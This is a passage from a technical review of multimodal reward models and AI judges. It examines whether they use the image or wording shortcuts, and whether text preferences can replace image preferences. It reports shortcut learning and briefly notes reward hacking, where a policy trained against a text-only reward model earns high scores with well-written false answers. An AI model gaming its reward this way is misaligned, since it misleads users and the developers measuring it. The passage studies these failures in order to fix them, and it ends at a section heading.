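A $\rho$ of 1 means that the model scores just as well without the images, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing without them. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, $\rho$ was 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions in MathVerse (a mathematics test with diagrams), 0.27 on those in BLINK, and −0.03 on MMStar, which is zero within the margin of error. Gains on MMStar are therefore better evidence of visual improvement than gains on MathVerse. In the MM-RLHF experiment, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 2.1 points on MathVerse but only 0.8 on MMStar.

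The same check could be applied to preference data, but the plot experiment doesn't carry over directly. A model can rarely guess an exact coordinate, so blind training on the plots earns almost no reward for correctness. A preference pair offers only two answers. A model that can't see the photo will favour the better one half the time by chance, and more often if the wording hints at it, so blind training always has something to learn from. Pairs whose better answer changes with the photo prevent this, because whatever a blind model learns from one photo, it must unlearn for the other. Ye and colleagues did not train on preferences, so their result supports this design only by analogy. A direct test would train one model on these pairs with the real photos and another with grey rectangles in their place.

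## Do reward models and AI judges look at the image?

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models on preference pairs about images and others on the same pairs with every image deleted. They then measured how often each model ranked new pairs correctly.

The three datasets differ in where their preferences come from. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's hallucinations. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations inserted. Each reward model was InternVL2-8B with one linear scoring layer, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs from the same dataset that each version ranked correctly.

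| Images in training | Images at test time | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. On POVID, a model that had never received an image was right 99.5% of the time. The models trained with images made some use of them, since their accuracy fell 2.8 points when the images were removed only at test time, though part of that drop may have occurred because the models were not used to input without images.

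These results show that the wording of the pairs reveals the preferred answer, but not whether a model trained with images relies on that wording. To test this, Li and colleagues evaluated each model on the two datasets it had not trained on, where the same phrases may not go with the better answer. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on unfamiliar data. In one of these tests, the POVID model fell from 100% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

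### The shortcut in POVID

The hallucinations in POVID often describe things irrelevant to the question. Suppose the chosen answer about the shop is "No, it reopens at 3" and the rejected one is "No, it reopens at 3, and a red bicycle is leaning by the door". A reward model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without checking the image for a bicycle. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, neither the model with the image nor the model without it scored the better answer higher.

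Answer length explains only a little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers would help on RLHF-V and hurt on POVID. When the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models remained nearly as accurate, so they must have picked up other patterns too.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with access to the image may still learn the wording instead because training favours whatever is easiest to learn. An image spreads its information over shapes, textures and background, while a few words in an answer can carry a strong hint. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified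 the task to every training frame, but the model never learned to use it, because the instructions were already enough to fit the data.

To measure how far a reward model depends on such patterns, Li and colleagues use a text-only model trained on the same pairs. It splits an unfamiliar test set into the pairs that it ranks correctly and the pairs that it gets wrong. The measure, shortcut-failure degradation, is the drop in the image model's accuracy between the two parts:

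$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only succeeds}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only fails}}$$

Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly. If the image model gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) but only 18 of the other 40 (45%), its degradation is 40 points. Its overall accuracy would be 69%, even though it does worse than guessing on the pairs where the wording misleads.

The measured gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Some gap would appear even without a shortcut, because two models with the same starting weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and a mislabeled pair makes both look wrong. The average therefore probably overstates the shortcut's effect, but the accuracy on unfamiliar data leaves little doubt that the shortcut exists.

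### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Developers could try to build datasets without such patterns, but Li and colleagues doubt that people can spot them all. They change how much each pair counts instead. Two reward models with the same starting weights train side by side, one with the images and one without. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the image model on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the text-only model, the pair gets the weight

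$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

and the image model minimises the average of $w\,\mathcal{L}$, with $w$ treated as a fixed number at each step. When the wording settles the matter, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is close to zero and so is the weight. When the text-only model fails and the image model succeeds, the weight approaches 1.

In the shop door example, the reward model with the photo gave "No, you'll have to wait" a 69% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.37. Suppose the text-only model gives that answer a 30% chance. Its loss is $-\log 0.30 = 1.2$, and the weight is $1.2/(1.2+0.37) = 0.76$. If the text-only model instead gives the right answer a 90% chance, its loss is 0.1 and the weight is $0.1/(0.1+0.37) = 0.21$. The pair counts 3.6 times as much in the first case as in the second, although the loss with the photo is the same in both.

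Unlike mDPO, this method needs no second image. Its weakness is that a text-only model also fails on mislabeled pairs. If both models have a loss of 1.2 on such a pair, the pair gets a weight of 0.5, more than twice that of the easy pair above.

Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The text-only model is needed only during training, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run.

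Li and colleagues also checked whether the better reward models choose better answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, a reward model selected one, and GPT-4o graded it. On the hallucination test, MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o also received the image.

| Reward model trained on | Weighting | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
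| VLFeedback | ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The new weights improved all nine results. On LLaVA-Bench, answers selected by the ordinary POVID model had scored lower than answers with no selection, and the weighting corrected this. But the choice of dataset mattered at least as much, since the ordinary VLFeedback model beat the reweighted RLHF-V model on all three tests. Two of the three gains on the hallucination test were also below 0.1, too small to rely on without repeated runs.

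### What the three reward benchmarks test

Developers usually choose a reward model or an AI judge by its benchmark score. The three main benchmarks differ in how strongly a high score indicates that the model uses the image.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,250 pairs for *VL-RewardBench*, of which 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general questions. For hallucination and general questions, they kept only pairs that four small vision-language models all misjudged and checked the labels by hand, which reduced 3,785 pairs to 932. This selection pushes some scores far below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, got 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, and the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B got 32.8%. If wording misled the small models, the benchmark contains many pairs whose wording also misleads other judges.

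The same selection makes the benchmark's best-known finding, that judges fail more often at perception than at reasoning, harder to interpret. Judges erred more than 67% of the time on both object existence and recognition, compared with 41.8% on reasoning. But the benchmark did not use small models to filter the reasoning pairs, so those pairs were probably easier.

GPT-4o got 65.4% of the pairs right at the benchmark's launch. Two months later, the highest average accuracy across the three categories was 70.0%, which *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported for its own reward model. The specialised models described earlier score in the low to mid seventies. There is no human accuracy for comparison, only the agreement between annotators on 100 pairs, which had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 0.70 would mean that annotators made the same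 choice in 85% of cases if the two choices were equally common.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks. Its 5,211 pairs of answers test correctness, general preference, expert knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. Experts paid $250 an hour labelled the long answers. For knowledge and mathematics, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so style gives little indication of which is correct. The experts also discarded 40% of these samples because the answer with the right result used faulty reasoning to reach it.

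Other parts of this benchmark are easy to judge without the image. In about a tenth of the pairs, the image shows a person and the question is, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The preferred answer is always "unclear", so a judge that always picks "unclear" gets all of these pairs right. The best models scored 72% overall in early 2025, and R1-Reward later reached 82%. Yasunaga and colleagues report that the models they tested fell short of human performance.

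Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 4,000 pairs, split equally between images generated from text, edited images, answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The candidates are often images, so a judge needs to see them to do much of the task. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) compares results in which GPT-4o scored 59.7%, GPT-5 72.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3%. People score above 90%, according to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). Apart from Kumar and colleagues' own, the models compared in *MJ1* date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap with people.

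### How much the image adds to a judge's accuracy

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that images raise judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by under 5%, based on tests of six general models with and without the images. GPT-4o ranked 57.9% of pairs correctly without the images and 61.1% with them. Across the six models, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, another benchmark with human preferences, the changes ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 points.

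Images can change many verdicts even when they raise accuracy only slightly. If they changed 200 verdicts out of 1,000, with 116 going from wrong to right and 84 from right to wrong, accuracy would rise by only 3.2 points. A small gain does show that the judges can get most of their accuracy on these benchmarks from the text alone.

Zou and colleagues trace much of that success to a preference for informative answers, meaning answers that add explanations, facts or examples. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o as a judge was right in 85.3% of those pairs, but in only 26.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Together these give the overall score:

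$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the same judge would score only about 56%. Always choosing the more informative answer would score 68%, slightly more than any of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested on this benchmark with the images included. GPT-4o's gap may be exaggerated because it also decided which answers were informative, but Llama-3.2-90B had a gap of 52.9 points. Substantial gaps remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

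### Why wording wins over what the judge can see

A judge might rank a false answer higher because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but doesn't use what it sees. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They pair a correct answer with a copy that changes a visual fact but keeps the reasoning plausible, and also ask the judge the visual question directly. When the judge fails to penalise the altered copy, they call it perceptual judgement bias.

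For the shop door, the altered answer might be "The clock shows 3:10 and the sign gives 3, so go ahead". A judge that reads the clock as 3:10 has a perception problem. If the judge correctly answers "2:40" when asked for the time, but still scores the altered answer at least as highly as the correct one, it has followed the text rather than the image.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the wrong judgement in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it misjudged after failing the direct question, and in 16.4% it misjudged after answering that question correctly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, was wrong in 23.5% of cases, and 14.1% of all cases were wrong judgements after a correct direct answer. So more than half of each judge's errors occurred even though it could apparently read the image, although one correct answer can be a lucky guess.

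The judges identified the better answer more than 80% of the time when the altered copy also contained bad reasoning, which was evident in the text. When only the visual fact was changed, their accuracy dropped by over ten points.

One likely reason for this is that a judge receives the picture along with the answer's description of it, which is already in words. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models with conflicting images and text and found that many answers copied the text. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but their adjustments were only 11% to 82% as large as an ideal observer's.

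The instructions also affect a judge's choice. Zou and colleagues note that common judging prompts ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. Only accuracy requires the image. A judge that follows all five criteria can therefore favour a detailed wrong answer even if it notices the error. However, people given the same criteria usually chose differently.

Kumar and colleagues attribute judges' neglect of the image to scoring after reasoning. They cite evidence that attention to the image decreases as a model writes, so a judge that reasons at length gives its score when that attention is weakest. This would explain why longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge attend more closely to the image.

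### Training on answers with one visual error

Park and colleagues trained the judge on the kind of error it misses. They took correct answers from an existing preference dataset and had a model alter details such as colour, number or position while keeping the reasoning fluent. A second version of each answer had faulty reasoning as well. They then used GRPO to train the judge to rank the correct answer first, the one with only the visual error second, and the one with both errors last. The reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 for one swap between neighbours, and 0 for the reverse order.

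Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B on 3,000 examples of this kind reduced its errors on altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors it made despite reading the image correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. This is the method's strongest result, but the test answers resemble the training answers because both contain deliberate visual errors. Inserting errors can also leave patterns in the wording that have nothing to do with the image, as it did in POVID.

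The improvement on ordinary human preferences was small. With ties excluded, the judge's agreement with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. A controlled comparison with 10,000 training examples suggests that the altered answers contributed little to such gains. Ordinary preference pairs raised agreement from 62.3% to 64.1%, altered answers to 64.4%, and altered answers with the ranking reward to 64.8%.

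The small differences may mean only that almost any extra training as a judge helped on this benchmark, although Park and colleagues read them as evidence for their dataset. Training on altered answers may still reduce perceptual judgement bias much more than training on ordinary pairs does, but their test of that bias includes no judge trained on ordinary pairs.

### Requiring observations before the verdict

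MJ1, a judge built by Kumar and colleagues, must first describe the images. It then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its description, compares the responses on set criteria and scores both. In the shop door example, it would write down that the clock shows 2:40 and the sign shows 3 before checking the claim that the user can go in.

The researchers first tried this order as a prompt, without any training, on 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images (19 more pairs correct) and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning (about nine more). The same untrained model scored 57.3% on all 1,000 reasoning pairs in the benchmark's standard results, so the choice of prompt and sample can affect accuracy more than writing observations first does.

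They then trained the model on 70,000 examples, with rewards for the right format, the correct verdict and consistency. To check consistency, they swapped the two responses and every reference to them in the analysis, then had the model redo only its final evaluation. The model earned the reward if its verdict switched too. Before they added this reward, the model had picked the first response about twice as often as the second.

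After training, MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 58.5% for the model it started from. That is an impressive rise for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. MJ1 scored 0.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro overall, a difference that could easily be chance with 4,000 pairs, and about three points lower on reasoning and on mixed text and images. Kumar and colleagues don't report results for a judge trained on the same data without the observations, so we can't tell whether that step caused the rise.

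In their one test of whether the procedure makes the judge use the image, they gave the untrained model the right images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the right images and lowest with images from other examples, and accuracy approached chance with both substitutes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the image-editing half of the test the judge has to compare the images themselves, and no judge could do that well without them.

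The consistency reward is also weak evidence that a judge looks at the image. A judge that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent when the two responses are swapped, even if it ignored the image. Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could write coherent observations unrelated to the image, and that the reward gives it no added incentive to look at the image when the text alone is enough to decide.

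Zou and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to caption the image before judging lowered its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 65.8%, and asking it to answer the question first lowered it to 65.1%. Their method, BIRCH, asks the judge to correct both candidate answers against the image, merge them into one reference, and then compare the candidates with that reference. This raised accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench.

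To correct "the clock shows 3:10", the judge has to check the disputed detail, so checking the answers' claims is probably more useful than describing the image in general. BIRCH takes about twice as long as ordinary judging and leaves much of the problem unsolved. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to only 45.3% in cases where people preferred the less informative answer. Zou and colleagues also corrected some of the benchmarks' labels themselves, so these scores are comparable only with one another.

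### A judge that misses an edit can look blind

Some researchers test judges by editing the image. For example, if they edit a clock in the image so that a false answer becomes true, a judge that looks at the clock should change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that many people misread such tests, because a judge that keeps its verdict may have ignored the image, or it may have used the original image and failed to take in the edit.

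They compare two scores. For the first, the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS), take the false answer "The clock shows 3:10, so the shop should be open". The judge assesses it with the original photo, where the clock shows 2:40, and again with an edited photo, where the clock really does show 3:10. The score is the share of verdicts that change, $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$, minus the share that change when the photo gets a harmless alteration, $\Delta_{\text{null}}$:

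$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

The second score, GEDR, uses only the original photo. It is the share of cases in which the judge rates the correct answer above the false one.

The link between them depends on a simplifying assumption, that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of the clock matches the time in the answer. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the judge reads the original clock correctly and $\pi_2$ the probability that it reads the edited one correctly. With the original photo, the judge rates the correct answer higher only if it reads 2:40, so GEDR equals $\pi_1$. If it never misreads the original as exactly 3:10, it starts by rejecting the false answer, and its verdict changes only if it reads 3:10 in the edited photo. So $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals $\pi_2$, and

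$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Suppose a judge detects the false answer in 80% of cases and changes its verdict after 50% of the edits and 5% of the harmless alterations. Its VGS is 0.45, which looks poor, but the formula gives $0.80 - 0.45 - 0.05 = 0.30$, so 30 points of the shortfall come from edits that did not register with the judge.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on questions from four datasets about charts, visual illusions, mathematics and science. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

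| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits ($\pi_1 - \pi_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

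GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. A judge that can't see the image should detect the error at most half the time, because the two answers differ only in a visual fact. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 while GEDR was above 0.5. Khanbayov and Kurban count these six cases as false alarms, in which an auditor would reject a judge for ignoring images it had used.

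The paper's clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on the science questions, with a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0.00, but it comes from only 22 questions. On the same dataset, the cut-off for turning scores into verdicts can hide real changes in the scores, so missed edits may not explain this result.

The argument is sound as a warning about low VGS scores, but it doesn't show that judges use images well. A GEDR just above 0.5 proves only that the image had some influence. In tests of the five open models without images, the highest rate was 0.64, about the same as the average of five judges in the table. None of those results differed reliably from 0.5, but the margin is uncertain with samples this small.

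Two more findings limit the theory. If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to perceive, larger edits should change more verdicts, but they didn't for three of the four judges tested on charts. The theory's main assumption also failed on the mathematics questions, because most of the judges tested for this scored a correct "yes" far above an equally correct "no". In the theory's favour, the researchers predicted in writing that GEDR would exceed VGS for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it did on all four datasets.

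The warning applies only to tests that edit the image. It can't explain the errors that Park and colleagues found with original images, where a judge answered the visual question correctly but then ranked the false answer at least as high as the correct one. It also doesn't affect the result that reward models trained without images rank familiar pairs almost as well as those trained with them.

A judge that changes many of its verdicts when the image is blanked out may only be detecting that the image is missing. When Khanbayov and Kurban replaced the image with a blank, the four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts, but they changed only 57% when given the wrong image. Four open models changed 24% of their verdicts with a blank and 41% with the wrong image.

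Neither new score is yet a reliable guide for a developer choosing a judge. In the nine-judge study, eight of the judges had to pick the best of several answers about charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong answer least often, in 11% of cases, despite its low scores in the table. VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest scores, did so in 42%.

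## Can preferences over text replace preferences over images?

Reward models can rank many answers about images from the wording alone, so they might learn part of the task from text preference data, which is far more plentiful. The evidence so far supports partial replacement. Text preferences have reduced the number of image preferences a good reward model needs, but reward models trained on text alone remain weak at detecting hallucinations.

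It helps to split the score roughly into two parts:

$$r(I,x,y) \approx g(x,y) + v(I,x,y)$$

Here $g$ covers what a reader can judge without the photo, such as relevance, sound reasoning and clear wording, and $v$ covers whether the answer fits the photo. Real reward models don't separate the two, but the split shows what a model can learn from text. A reader needs only $g$ to choose between "No, you'll have to wait" and a paragraph on the history of shop signs. But "No, you'll have to wait" and "Yes, go ahead" have nearly the same $g$, so the choice between them depends on $v$.

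Text preferences may still help with $v$ indirectly. Suppose a text prompt reads "The shop reopens at 3 and it is now 2:40. Can I go in?" A reward model that learns to prefer "No" has learned to check an answer against the facts it was given. This check might also work when the facts come from a photo, because image patches reach the language model in the same format as words. But it can't work if the model misreads the clock in the photo, and training on text can't teach the model to read a clock.

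### MSRL, from text to images

*MSRL* describes a reward model built on this idea. The model, which is based on the vision-language model InternVL3.5, writes an analysis of two answers and then picks one.

The researchers first had the model imitate 40,000 text comparisons with written explanations. They then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences, giving the model one point for the right choice and one for the right format. They froze the image encoder and the projection layer during this stage because the data contained no images.

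The researchers next trained the model on about 20,000 preferences about images and videos, replacing each picture or clip with a caption by GPT-5. For the shop door, the model might receive "a glass door with a sign reading 'back at 3' and a clock showing 2:40". The model also earned 0.2 points for naming the type of task, such as image understanding or video generation. The researchers mixed in one earlier example for every five new ones to keep the model from forgetting what it learned in the text stage.

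A distillation step then transferred this skill from captions to images. The caption-trained model wrote several analyses of each pair, and the researchers kept the most confident one that agreed with the majority verdict. The model then learned to produce both the caption and this analysis from the image. This step needs no human judgement because the majority verdict serves as the label.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 20,000 preferences with the real images and videos. Some 8,000 of them concerned questions about images.

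The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of answers about images. A baseline trained only on the image and video preferences averaged 66.6%. On Multimodal RewardBench, the average rose from 76.2% to 80.5%. The same training method raised accuracy on generated images from 70.2% to 75.7%.

The baseline is not an ideal match because its listed settings (one pass through the data, no written explanations) suggest ordinary supervised training. Some of the gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning or from writing an analysis. Versions of the model that omit one stage give a better idea of what the text contributed. The table shows percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

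| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, image and video preferences only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

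Leaving out the text stage lowered performance by 7.1 points, more than twice the 3.3-point drop from leaving out the final image stage. Leaving out distillation lowered it by 2.5 points, and leaving out the captions lowered it by 1.6. The text stage includes the 40,000 written explanations, so preferences don't account for all of the 7.1 points.

Even the version in the last row learned which answers about pictures were better, because the caption stage takes its labels from preferences about images and videos. None of the versions in the table learned from text preferences alone, so the table doesn't show that a reward model can do without image preferences.

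### Which questions improved

If text preferences mainly teach $g$, they should help least with hallucination. The 8-billion-parameter model's results fit this expectation, with gains over the baseline of 18.2 points on general questions, 6.0 on reasoning and only 3.7 on hallucination. The general category is the benchmark's smallest, but it counts for a third of the average score and accounts for about two-thirds of the 9.3-point average gain. If every pair counted equally, the gain would be 6.4 points.

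The 4-billion-parameter model shows the opposite pattern. Its hallucination score rose by 15.1 points, from 65.4% to 80.5%, while its scores on general questions and reasoning rose by 5.8 and 6.9 points. The smaller model ended up with a better hallucination score than the larger one. Results this uneven make either model's category scores weak evidence about what models learn from text preferences.

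On Multimodal RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 12.1 points on safety and 5.2 on knowledge, but only 1.3 on short questions about images. General correctness, preference and reasoning together fell by 1.5 points. Safety accounts for about 70% of the average gain, and some safety examples are easy to judge without the image.

### An earlier version with 5,000 image pairs

MSRL extends the method in *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), which trained a single-score reward model on text preferences, then on captions, then on images. *RoVRM* used UltraFeedback for text (over 340,000 pairs) and RLAIF-V for images (about 83,000 pairs). AI models supplied the preferences in both collections.

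They calculated how each pair would change the reward model's weights, then kept only the text pairs whose changes were closest to those from the caption pairs. They chose the caption pairs the same way, by comparing them with the image pairs. About 20,000 text pairs worked better than 40,000.

To test the reward model, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B write eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

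| Measure | No reward model | Trained on images only | Trained on text, captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench score | 66.7 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 55.0% | 47.9% | 40.6% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.9% |
| Annotated objects mentioned (coverage) | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.2% |

Hallucination fell while coverage rose, so the reward model wasn't simply selecting shorter descriptions. Wang and colleagues say the text preferences made the reward model better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. That would be the indirect help with $v$ described above, but they did not test this explanation.

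Reinforcement learning against the same reward model also lowered hallucination on AMBER, to 23.4%, compared with 29.1% for the reward model trained only on images. Coverage fell slightly this time, from 49.1% to 48.2%. When the researchers left out the text stage but kept the captions and images, the hallucination rate was 35.0%, worse than with images alone. There is no obvious reason adding captions should do that much harm, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

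The text also helped without a separate reward model. After ordinary DPO on image pairs, 22.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions contained hallucinations. Training on text and captions first lowered this to 17.6%, again with slightly higher coverage.

After the text stage, a reward model trained on 5,000 image pairs was about as good as one trained on all 83,000 without the text stage. Using no image pairs gave worse results, especially in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking is the likely reason, since a reward model that cannot check answers against the image also gives high scores to well-written false ones.

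### Reward models trained on text alone

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They trained the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a reward model on one dataset at a time. The table shows six of their results in per cent. The hallucination scores come from VL-RewardBench and the others from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination | Short questions about images | Knowledge | Safety and bias |
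|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 92.4 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| R1-Reward (images) | 200,000 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 38.2 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 95.5 | 84.0 | 59.2 | 97.7 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 62.6 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 60.4 | 83.0 | 64.4 | 94.7 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 57.6 | 85.6 | 65.4 | 85.4 |

Training on text preferences did as well as training on image preferences in every column except hallucination, where it trailed by at least 16 points. Its scores of 83% to 86% on short questions about images are more surprising. Qwen2.5-VL could already interpret images before this training, and text preferences seem to have been enough for it to use that ability to score well on simple questions.

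The hallucination gap probably overstates how much better the image-trained models are at interpreting images. RLAIF-V targets hallucination, so its reward model may have learned a wording shortcut like the one in POVID. The R1-Reward data cover a wider range of tasks and gave a much smaller lead.

Text-trained models had no clear advantage on reasoning. On mathematics questions, the text-trained models in the table scored 73% to 77%, while the R1-Reward and MMPR models scored 79% and 75%. The published VL-RewardBench reasoning scores don't show whether text training helps, because each text-trained model's score equals the mean of its scores for hallucination and general questions. This is probably a mistake in the table.

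The choice of dataset can matter more than whether it contains images. A model trained on Omni-Align's 120,000 image pairs scored only 46.0% on VL-RewardBench, and one trained on SHP's 348,000 text pairs scored 35.9%. Zhang and colleagues left both datasets out of their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs from three image and four text datasets. It scored 92.2% on hallucination, close to the best image-trained models, and 81.8% on reasoning, well above the 68.6% from the best single image dataset. Combining image and text data therefore looks better than using either alone, though the final model was also trained on more data than any of the others.

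### Adding a text reward model's weights

A developer can also transfer text preferences without any further training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combined the weights of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with those of a text reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM. Both descend from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so the layers they share have matching weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for the ancestor's weights, the basic method adds up what each descendant changed:

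$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_0) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in the vision model and 0.47 in the reward model. With $\lambda = 1$, the merged weight is $0.50 + 0.06 - 0.03 = 0.53$. The merged model keeps the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's scoring layer. A variant called DARE first drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, so fewer changes can conflict. It gave the best result on VL-RewardBench, shown here in per cent.

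| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model, prompted to judge | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Text reward model, no image | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Text reward model with a description of the image | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Merged model | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |

The largest gain is on hallucination, the category where text should help least. The gain is large partly because it starts from only 38%. The benchmark's hallucination pairs are ones that misled small models, so a judge could improve on that score just by no longer being misled.

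But the merged model does use the image. Without it, overall accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. The researchers also had the model choose among eight answers to questions from TextVQA, which require reading text in photos, such as a shop sign. It chose correctly 58.8% of the time with the photos and 36.2% without them, compared with 48.2% for random choice. On the standard questions of MMMU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, it did slightly better without the images (32.1%) than with them (30.3%), and both figures are close to the 29.2% for random choice.

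So text preferences can teach a model that already reads images how to judge. Li and colleagues still needed 400 image preferences to choose settings such as $\lambda$, but that is far fewer than ordinary training requires. The merged model's 61.7% on hallucination is within the 58% to 63% range that text-only training gave in *BaseReward*, despite the different models and methods. Adding image preferences has produced scores well above that range.

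### Preferences about images can repair text abilities

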